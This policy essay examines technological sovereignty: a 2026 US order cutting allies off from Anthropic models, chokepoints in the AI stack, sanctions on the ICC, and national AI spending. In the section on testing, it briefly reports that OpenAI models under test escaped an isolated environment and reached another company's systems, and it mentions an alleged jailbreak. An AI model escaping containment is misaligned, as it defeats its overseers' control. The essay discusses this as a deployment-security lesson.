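# Technological sovereignty and the withholding of AI between allies

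## What is technological sovereignty?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the American company Anthropic switched off its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, including those in countries allied to the United States. It did so because the US government had ordered it to deny the models to all foreign nationals.

Those countries lacked technological sovereignty, a state's ability to use, control and replace the technologies it depends on without another state's permission. A state can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, a firm in Munich could use Fable 5 on the morning of 12 June but had no control over the model, which ran on computers that Anthropic managed. The most readily available replacements, Anthropic's older models and those of its rival OpenAI, were also American and subject to the same government.

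German institutes have done much of the work of defining technological sovereignty. Fraunhofer ISI, which studies innovation policy, defines it as the ability of a state or federation of states to provide the technologies it deems critical, either by developing them or by sourcing them from abroad "without one-sided structural dependency". DLR Projektträger (2025), an agency that manages publicly funded research, stresses guaranteed access at all times and adds that a state should help set standards in world markets. In *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy*, Edler, Blind and colleagues (2023) treat sovereignty as a means to other ends, chiefly a competitive economy. They reject naive globalism for overlooking the risks of collaboration, and near-autarky for overlooking its own costs.

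None of these definitions requires a state to make everything itself. Producing a technology entirely at home is self-sufficiency, the strongest and rarest form of technological sovereignty. In a companion paper, DLR Projektträger (2025) argues that because public budgets are limited, a country should concentrate its research where it has a comparative advantage. It can import other technologies from "friendly" countries, as long as it does not come to depend one-sidedly on any of them. That condition matters because even a friendly country can cut off the supply, as the June order showed, and a second supplier protects a buyer better than a good relationship with the first.

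Technological sovereignty overlaps with strategic autonomy and data sovereignty. Strategic autonomy, a term from foreign and defence policy, is broader. It means a state's capacity to decide and act on its own, which requires troops, money and political will as well as technology. Data sovereignty is narrower and means jurisdiction over data and the machines that store and process them. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish it from data localisation, a legal requirement to store data inside the country. A foreign company can still manage data stored under such a requirement.

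Digital sovereignty is the loosest of these terms. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, found that politicians claimed it for states, companies and individuals, usually as an aspiration and seldom as a power anyone already had. They call the concept "highly contested" and treat it more as a way of arguing about policy than as a legal category. Its vagueness helps to explain its popularity because, as *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* notes, politicians of any party can project their own priorities onto it.

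Companies also use the word to sell products. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models to governments. It sorts their claims by four older senses of sovereignty: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outsiders from that authority, and recognition by other states. A cloud service that keeps European data in Europe offers sovereignty only in the first sense. On 12 June, it would not have helped a customer whose chosen model was Fable 5.

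### Who controls the AI stack

An AI service depends on chips, data centres and energy, models, data, applications and skilled people, which together are called the AI stack. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country could control the whole stack. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, takes donations from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, all of which profit when countries buy from abroad. Independent figures on the chip industry nevertheless support their conclusion.

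The chip trade has several chokepoints, places in a supply network whose controller can cut others off. American companies dominate chip design. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share at about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own chips. China's Huawei accounted for roughly 6 per cent of chips in 2025 and relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US rules restrict its access to TSMC.

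TSMC, based in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them, although it is now building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Their most expensive component, high-bandwidth memory, comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers need specialised equipment, above all extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines.

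The United States therefore depends on its partners too, and in principle the Dutch government has as strong a hold over the AI industry as any. But if ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, existing factories would keep producing chips for some time, whereas a provider can cut off access to a model on a distant server in an evening. The Dutch chokepoint would therefore give the Netherlands little protection in a sudden dispute.

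Most finished AI chips go into data centres that a few American companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Google alone holding about a quarter. All except Meta are major cloud companies, which rent computing power to others, and even OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use.

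National shares of AI computing power depend on what one counts. By destination, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves some 18 per cent for every other country, including all of America's allies. By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that estimate leaves out capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate amount to roughly a third of China's total computing power. In May 2025, Epoch AI had put China's share at 15 per cent and the United States' at about three-quarters, but it was measuring the performance of chip clusters, so the lower Chinese figures are not evidence of a decline.

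A computer's location also doesn't determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many such machines remotely. A laboratory in Paris can train a model on a computer in Texas for as long as the owner and the owner's government allow it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. In practice, the companies that build them are based in two producer states, the United States and China. Every other country is a dependent state, which must obtain frontier models from a producer. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from Europe, one French and one British. The gap in frontier models is probably wider, because "notable" is a looser standard. Epoch AI's curators,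 who compile the list, also admit models for historical significance or frequent citation. By contrast, Tanner and colleagues' map ranks the European Union as a leader in models, based on its member states. Their ranking uses a cumulative count since 2017, which favours countries whose output has since fallen behind.

How a developer releases a model matters as much as where the developer is. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model the developer hosts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable chips can then download and run the model without the developer's consent, and no government can recall the copies. Tanner and colleagues write that some Chinese open models may have overtaken the leading models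 in adoption. A dependent state can use an open-weight model and has a good deal of control over it, but the next version is still up to the developer. Singh and Sengupta add that updates and links to outside services can reintroduce foreign dependence into a model that began as a domestic one.

Data and applications are spread more widely. Tanner and colleagues list Australia, Canada and Indonesia among the leaders in data. Allies come closest to the United States in the layer of skilled people. Stanford HAI, using data that leave out China, counted about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, against 48,500 in Germany, 34,400 in Britain, 31,500 in Canada and 18,800 in France. Together, those four allies have about three-fifths as many as the United States, a far larger proportion than for chips.

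### What allies owe each other

Many of the states on this map are military allies, but a defence alliance covers very little of what the map contains. Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, members agree to regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and each agrees to respond with "such action as it deems necessary". They also promise to help each other build up their capacity to resist attack and to encourage economic collaboration. No article obliges a member to hand over a chip design, an AI model or knowledge of a software flaw. Allies who want to share such things negotiate separate agreements, which they can make as narrow as they like.

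A government can deny an AI model to its allies without breaching the terms of the treaty. The allies' best counter-argument is that the treaty promises mutual aid, and withholding a model their forces need to defend themselves weakens the common defence. But the treaty lets each member judge what aid it owes.

Allies also compete with one another for markets, people and influence. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to have allies build on American technology, and a federal programme now promotes the export of whole packages of hardware, models and security tools. Each sale earns the seller money and makes the buyer more dependent. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 more AI authors and inventors moved to the United States than left it, although the American inflow had shrunk to a fraction of its 2022 peak, while Canada and Germany lost more than they gained. Some governments also build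 AI industries partly to gain more influence in negotiations over international rules.

Tanner and colleagues report that American tariffs, and threats of tariffs and even military force over Greenland, have more recently led allies to doubt both the alliance and the dependability of American AI. Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO member.

### How export controls reach a model

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign persons. The government may approve an exporter's application, refuse it or attach conditions. The United States has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and April 2025, then partly loosened them later in 2025. The United States and several allies also control exports of chipmaking machines. Export controls can also apply within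 a country. Fortune (2026) reported that the June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lawmakers designed such rules with physical goods in mind. Someone must ship a chip, so officials can stop it at the point of sale or at the border, though they can also miss it, as the smuggling estimates show. Once it has arrived, the buyer keeps it, and it goes on working whatever the seller's government later decides.

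Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly at almost no cost. A government can prevent their release, but afterwards it can no longer control who has them. Recipients still need chips to run the model, which is one reason why governments that worry about models also control chips.

When a model is served over the internet, its weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the user sends a question and receives an answer. This gives the developer's government far more power over foreign users than it has over foreign owners of chips, because it can end or restore their access at any moment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation,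 the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of its kind of American export control powers.

Controls are also harder to target when a model is provided remotely. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic said it had to cut off all customers to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access to the models too. The order did not distinguish allies from adversaries, so a British civil servant and a Chinese army officer both counted as foreign nationals.

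Any dependent state can now expect that an ally might do this again, which raises three questions. Why do governments with powerful allies want AI of their own, and how much of it could they build? Why do allies withhold models, data and discoveries from one another when sharing them could strengthen the alliance? And what happens to common rules for AI when the states negotiating them withhold from each other the systems those rules cover?

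## Why do governments want their own AI?

Governments have six main reasons for wanting their own AI. They fear that a supplier's government could cut them off, spy on them through the supplier, or apply its own laws to their data. They also want to keep money and skilled people at home, to use their armed forces without asking another country's permission, and to have AI that works well in their own language. Governments would still have several of these reasons even if the United States never cut off an ally again.

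### Six motives

Governments already feared losing access to American technology before the order of June 2026. In March 2025 the Dutch parliament called on its government to move away from American software and create a cloud under Dutch control, according to *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. American providers supply two-thirds of the cloud services used in the European Union, so one order to a few companies could stop work in ministries across the continent. In late June 2026 the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains. His first request was a guarantee of access to advanced American chips and models, but the EU did not get even an informal one, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

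Surveillance is a less visible danger, because the supplier's government gains most when service continues as normal. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the United States was collecting data in bulk through American technology and telecoms companies, including data about allies' citizens. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) quotes a former NSA director, Michael Hayden, on why the agency used those companies: "This is a home game for us." AI makes such surveillance more damaging because officials put their reasoning into it. A diplomat who asks a foreign model to weigh two negotiating positions discloses both to anyone who can read the logs. Still, European governments spy on one another and rely on American intelligence for their own security, so a domestic model would close only one of several channels for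 spying.

The United States openly applies its laws to data and companies abroad. The CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from American providers wherever it is stored, and US sanctions can bind companies with no presence in the United States. When Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". A 2016 French parliamentary report had said that Europeans accepted the reach of American law because they shared values and interests with the United States, but warned that Washington should not abuse what some saw as "a form of imperium in the domain of law".

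Governments also want their own AI for economic reasons. A subscription to a foreign model is an import, and the profit helps to pay for the supplier's next model and for the salaries that draw engineers abroad. CSIS puts digital services trade between the United States and the EU at $848 billion in 2023, when the United States ran a services surplus of nearly $123 billion. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, French officials put much of their effort into promoting Mistral, France's leading model developer, and President Macron courted investors with a pledge to "simplify" EU rules. The US government has the same motive. Vice President Vance has faulted earlier administrations for "sending so much of our industrial base to other countries".

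Armed forces that run on another country's technology may need that country's consent to act. Even Sweden's Gripen fighter contains much American-controlled technology, and Washington could refuse to license such parts or forbid a European country to pass weapons containing them on to Ukraine. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI with air power, where a country that buys aircraft it cannot design or build will always rely on a foreign partner. Doubts about American reliability have already affected budgets. In March 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed an $866 billion defence plan called "ReArm Europe".

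English dominates the text used to train AI models, and Frazier wrote in 2025 that speakers of Arabic, Thai or Punjabi got markedly worse results in their own languages. A government can close much of this gap by collecting good texts in its language and adapting an existing open-weight model to them. Language is therefore a strong reason to control data but only a weak one to build a frontier model. Some programmes that look cultural have other aims. Noetra, a state-backed Japanese venture, is developing Japanese models mainly for robots, factories and other industrial uses.

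Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, argues that states are also reacting to the companies themselves. A handful of firms decide who may use advanced AI and on what terms, and trade rules do little to restrain them because governments wrote those rules to restrain one another. A domestic company could behave just as badly, but its government would at least have the power to regulate it.

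### How a network becomes a weapon

Only a few states can cut off or spy on their allies in this way, and Farrell and Newman explain why. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines their concept of weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. In Farrell and Newman's account, businesses build the network for commercial reasons and governments discover its uses later.

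A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and ties that carry money or information between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest model, a newcomer is ten times as likely to link to a node with ten ties as to a node with one. Many services also become more useful as more people join them, and the operators of busy nodes learn more from their traffic. These advantages compound until a few nodes become hubs. Hubs are then hard to leave, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

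In the early 1970s a New York bank, later renamed Citibank, was developing its own messaging system. Other American and European banks feared becoming dependent on it, so they set up SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks now arrange international payments. They made it a cooperative and placed its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT then became a hub itself, growing from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

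A state with jurisdiction over a network hub can demand the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also bar others from the hub or punish them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that can command the hub's owner. The EU had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions.

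Farrell and Newman found in 2019 that the United States used only the "panopticon effect" on the internet. It could compel American companies to hand over data, but it lacked the institutions to make them shut other countries out. That limit no longer holds for AI, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to impose such a cutoff.

Frontier models fit Farrell and Newman's theory imperfectly. They have some features of a hub, since there are few suppliers and the largest earn the most money to spend on the next model. But a ministry in Madrid gains little when a ministry in Munich uses the same model. It can switch models on its own, whereas a bank that left SWIFT would lose its connection to other banks. Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, is a clearer case of a hub, because developers have written so much software for it that changing chips means rewriting code.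 Farrell and Newman exclude commodities such as oil from their theory because buyers can usually find another seller. If several countries offered equally good models, AI would become more like those commodities, and countries would have less power to cut others off.

When a state uses its control of a network hub to coerce others, it gives them a reason to leave. States stay in a network as long as they expect its benefits to outweigh its harms, and each act of coercion increases the harm they expect. Farrell and Newman describe how an American move to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from supply chains led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They expected the greatest damage to come from allies, who use American networks most heavily and also control important nodes of their own or could build alternatives. The State Department appears to have seen this risk. In August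 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter telling partner governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the wording could also cover an independent project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had sent the letter.

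### Why allies doubt promises of access

According to *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984), an ally fears that its partner may abandon it if it commits too weakly, but also that it may be trapped in its partner's quarrels if it commits too firmly.

Technology makes allies fear both entrapment and abandonment. France at first opposed EU membership of Pax Silica because it feared entrapment in Washington's contest with China. It relented only after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, such as those on ASML's machines. Viola's request for guaranteed access came from the fear of abandonment. Snyder reserved "abandonment" for an ally that breaks a specific obligation, and no treaty obliges the United States to supply AI. But allies have the same problem if support disappears when they need it.

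Snyder observed that NATO's European members depended directly on the United States for protection, while the United States needed them mainly to contain the Soviet Union. He also noted that an ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. Both observations fit AI well. Washington wants allies as customers, partly to keep them away from Chinese technology, and it gains leverage by leaving the terms of access vague.

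An American president's promise of access would matter most in a crisis, when the president would have the strongest reason to break it. A successor could revoke it, and no court could force the United States to honour it. Recent policy gives allies little reason to rely on such a promise. Near the end of its term, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. The top tier had 18 countries and left out some NATO members. The Trump administration has since reversed two controls of its own, on chips for China in 2025 and on Anthropic's models in June 2026. None of this proves bad faith towards allies, but a ministry choosing a system for the next ten years has to plan for the possibility that its access will change.

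An act of Congress would be harder to undo than an executive promise, though a later Congress could repeal it. Companies can offer stronger assurances. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that if any government ordered the company to suspend cloud services in Europe, it would go to court, keep backup data in Switzerland and give Europeans access to the relevant data and code. The Swiss backup is the most convincing part, because data stored abroad are harder for an American order to reach. A developer could similarly store a frontier model's weights in an allied country, but Washington would then lose much of its control over them.

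### Is there a kill switch?

In early 2025 the United States cut off intelligence and weapons deliveries to Ukraine, a partner but not a treaty ally, showing that it would withdraw help in wartime. Rumours then spread in Europe that it could also remotely disable F-35 fighters. CSIS reported these as rumours, and they remain the weakest evidence in the debate. The United States could, however, stop a hosted AI service without any hidden device.

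The case Europeans cite most often is that of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, who lost the use of a Microsoft email account after President Trump sanctioned him on 6 February 2025. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. That same month, *Artificial Sanctions* (Thorne, 2025) explained that Americans, including American companies, may not provide services to a sanctioned person and risk civil and criminal penalties if they do.

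The parties disagree about who disconnected Khan's email address. In *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press in May 2025 that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled the address and Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" and had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. It did not say who disconnected the address. Satariano and Smialek (2025) then reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account, a decision they said was made in consultation with the court.

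British MPs later heard a third version of events from Hugh Milward of Microsoft, a witness at the hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Milward attributed the disconnection to the court rather than Microsoft, and the company then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record. Microsoft still maintains that the court made the decisions about user access.

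Both sides accept that the sanctions came first, that Microsoft took part in the process and that the court as a whole kept its services, so the claim that Microsoft shut down the ICC is false. The dispute over the last step matters less than it seems, because American law had made it risky for Microsoft to keep serving Khan whatever the court wanted.

The sanctions have since spread. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands. IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026) reports that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, lost access to Visa, Amazon and Airbnb, and warned two European commissioners that the same could happen to any European official. The court dropped Microsoft in October 2025 and adopted openDesk, a German office suite.

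On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, with the stated aim of "crippling its ability to operate". The governing bureau of the court's member states called the sanctions "coercive measures". National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes four licences that let some dealings continue, the broadest until 7 April 2027. Another covers email, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a legal scholar quoted in Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, thinks that licence is an attempt to avoid strengthening the argument of Europe's sovereignty movement. If Harrell is right, the fear that allies will leave already restrains Washington, much as Farrell and Newman would expect.

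The ICC case shows that Washington will deny American services to people and institutions in allied countries as a means of pressure, although the ICC is not a state and none of these services was a frontier model.

Reiners argues that the June 2026 shutoff was a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and not an attempt to coerce allies. In his account, the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. A White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop selling. The course of events supports him. Coercion requires a demand, and neither Reiners nor Brookings reports one. The order also affected American customers, and the government soon withdrew it.

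Although Brookings does not address Reiners directly, it answers him by noting that governments can restrict access, withdraw licences and put pressure on companies, whatever their reasons. A hospital that loses a model in the middle of a working day is no better off if nobody meant to harm it. An accidental shutoff is in one respect worse than a coercive one, because an ally can end coercion by giving way but has nothing to concede when the cause is a security scare in Washington. Reiners himself recommends that the United States guarantee access, which would be unnecessary if the absence of hostile intent were enough to protect allies.

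He is right that the phrase "kill switch" exaggerates the danger. It suggests that Washington keeps a weapon ready to use against Europe, and the June order is poor evidence of that. An 18-day interruption justifies having a tested substitute for every important use but not, without further argument, the expense of a national frontier model.

### Telling security from protectionism

Governments have an incentive to describe industrial policy as security policy. Weymouth notes that measures such as export controls, platform bans and rules on where data may be stored largely escape World Trade Organization rules or fall under their national security exceptions. A government that wants to protect a domestic firm from competition can use the same exceptions.

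One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the policy would reduce the danger used to justify it. Buying from Mistral instead of an American developer puts the model under French jurisdiction, but Brookings reports that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves Japan exposed to American chip controls. Such projects may be good investments, but they reduce dependence less than their supporters suggest.

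A government's treatment of other foreign suppliers also helps show why it wants its own AI. A government worried about an American cut-off should welcome a reliable supplier from a third country. If it insists on a national one, it needs to explain what the third country might do to it. The Dutch parliament's demand for a cloud under specifically Dutch control therefore needs more justification than a demand for one outside American control.

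Security concerns also justify a narrower policy than protectionism does. Brookings recommends concentrating on power grids, hospitals, telecoms and defence, where control over the operator matters more than price. Elsewhere, it would adapt existing open-weight models instead of "duplicating" them "for symbolic reasons". A policy that covers every public purchase, including meeting-room software, is probably meant to protect an industry. The same is probably true of a policy that subsidises a national champion but spends nothing on preparations that win few votes but reduce the harm of a cut-off, such as buying spare chips, moving workloads between suppliers or testing a fallback model.

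Most national programmes will pass some of these tests and fail others, because ministers want jobs as well as safety. The ICC is a rare unambiguous case, because it replaced Microsoft even though it has no software industry to protect.

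## How far can a country supply itself?

A rich country without a frontier developer can run AI models on its own soil, adapt them to its language and test them for a few hundred million dollars or less. It cannot train a frontier model, and it cannot make the most advanced chips alone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) reach this conclusion in *Sovereign by necessity* by pricing the parts of the AI stack separately. Both work at the University of Surrey in Britain, a country with strong AI research but no American-scale developer under its own control.

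### What each layer costs

Most of the costs below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe them as order-of-magnitude estimates. The chip figure covers all types of semiconductors and comes from Jahangir (2026), *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*.

| Layer | What a country would pay for | Rough cost | What would still come from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
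| Chips | A larger semiconductor industry | €52 billion, public and private, under the EU's 2023 Chips Act | Nearly all advanced AI chips |
| Data centres and energy | A cluster of 100,000 AI processors | $3 billion to $5 billion, plus 130 to 180 megawatts of power | The processors |
| Frontier models | One training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, over $1 billion by 2027 | The processors |
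| Adapted models | Further training of an open-weight model on local data | Under $10 million per model | The original model |
| Running models | Servers for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The processors and usually the model |
| Data | Control of national data and legal powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Little |
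| Testing and skilled people | Evaluators and engineers | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to closed models |

Frontier training is out of reach because its cost rises faster than any public budget. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Over three years, the cost would rise about 14-fold at the slower rate and 43-fold at the faster one, so a finance ministry that planned with the wrong rate could be off by a factor of three.

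Both rates also leave out much of what a newcomer would pay. They cover only the energy for the final run and the cost of the hardware for the share of its working life that the run uses. A country starting from nothing has to buy the whole cluster, hire the researchers and pay for earlier experiments. Growth may now be slowing because power, capital and data are running short, but a state would still have to spend more each year to keep up.

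Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI needs more correction. They took the number from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The index relied on an Epoch AI estimate of June 2025. Epoch AI's figures of October 2026, which use a different counting method, put the two countries' share at 82 per cent.

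Spending has so far achieved the least in chips. In 2023 the EU set a goal of doubling its share of the world semiconductor market to 20 per cent by 2030, but Jahangir reports that the share is still below 10 per cent.

A data centre is easier to buy, but connecting it to the grid can take years, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

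The cost of building AI models below the frontier falls quickly. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a more than twentyfold reduction in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

A South Korean consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean-language model with 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days on no more than 1,536 Nvidia processors. Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster price implies $30,000 to $50,000 per processor, so 1,536 of them would cost between $46 million and $77 million.

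A country's own model can be useful without being among the best. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

Running a trained model (inference) costs far less than training one. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 processors for its open-weight model Kimi K3, which would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million at the same prices. To serve all its ministries, a government would need many such installations, plus staff and buildings, bringing the total to tens of millions of dollars.

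Testing and containment depend more on people than on machines. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from what the company believed was an isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the inadequate isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards. They argue that much of the near-term danger lies in how organisations deploy models. Even a ministry that doesn't own a frontier model can give an AI agent only the passwords its task requires, separate the agent's network from others and keep logs that reveal a runaway process. Testing is harder for a country to do alone, because the developer of a closed model decides how much outsiders may examine.

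### What governments are buying

CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts material public money into domestic computing, models or data. By mid-2026 CNAS had found 184 such projects in 67 countries and the EU, up from one in January 2023. Forty per cent of the countries were backing only one project. Only a handful, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, had programmes operating in all three of computing, models and data.

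Spending is far more concentrated among countries than projects are. According to CNAS, the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures overstate actual spending, because they include money that governments have announced but not spent.

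More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share is probably higher, since the processors are not listed for some entries in the index. A national data centre can free a government from an American cloud company, but the government then depends on an American chip designer. This is still an improvement in a sudden dispute, because processors already installed keep working.

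Public AI spending in the larger allied countries looks small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Stanford HAI counted about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 across the European countries it studied, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The full $3.7 billion would buy roughly one cluster of 100,000 processors.

Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in domestic firms. A £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer, though some of these sums may overlap. France has pledged €100 million towards a European computing centre and spent €25 million on an extension to its Adastra supercomputer, which uses processors from the American company AMD. South Korea funds its national models through grants of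 undisclosed size, and SK Telecom bought its own processors for A.X K1. Japan is one of the two largest spenders in the CNAS index, but its Noetra venture also plans to train on American processors, from Nvidia.

The EU's plans are larger and less certain. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic shutdown, the European Commission proposed a technology sovereignty package. One of its laws would sort cloud services for public bodies into four tiers by who owns them, where they process data and whom they depend on. The strictest tier would in effect exclude companies subject to foreign law. The Commission estimates that only 1 per cent of public services are sensitive enough to need this tier, so most of the market would stay open to American providers. A second law would let the Commission order chipmakers to prioritise certain production in a shortage, even if they had to break existing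 contracts.

The package also names €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud services and AI. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly targets for raising investment, much of it private. The EU already spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly from American companies. The €420 billion that the Commission hopes to attract over several years is therefore about what the EU spends on IT in nineteen months.

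The EU's most concrete project is a set of up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives their minimum sizes as 75,000 processors at four sites and 100,000 at the other three. At those sizes, all seven would hold about 600,000. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Colossus 2, a single site belonging to the American company SpaceXAI, already has some 550,000 processors, with a million planned.

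The headline budget is €30 billion, or about €50,000 per processor, which suggests that Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster price is of the right order. Governments are to supply about a third and private investors the rest. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and more depends on a long-term EU budget that the member states have yet to agree on. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, a Romanian report based on Politico's, says that 18 of the 27 member states have pledged a total of about €3 billion. About €6 billion of the planned public money therefore has no source.

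The timetable has slipped too. The Commission first asked for AI gigafactory bids by 12 November 2026. In late October, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. Bidders seldom submit weeks early, so the lack of bids meant little, but the further delays are more significant. EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, moved the deadline for one part of the tender to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to complete their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Bidders for the other part now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

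### Substitutes for making it at home

A country that cannot train a frontier model can download an open-weight one instead, and the most capable of these are Chinese. They trail the best closed models, especially at hacking, but Woodward and Rogoyski think a state that falls back on one may now get a capable general-purpose system. CNAS found that Chinese models were largely absent from sovereign projects before 2025 and had reached six countries by mid-2026. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from another Chinese company. None of the six is in NATO. Among governments that disclose which model they started from, Meta's Llama is still the most common choice.

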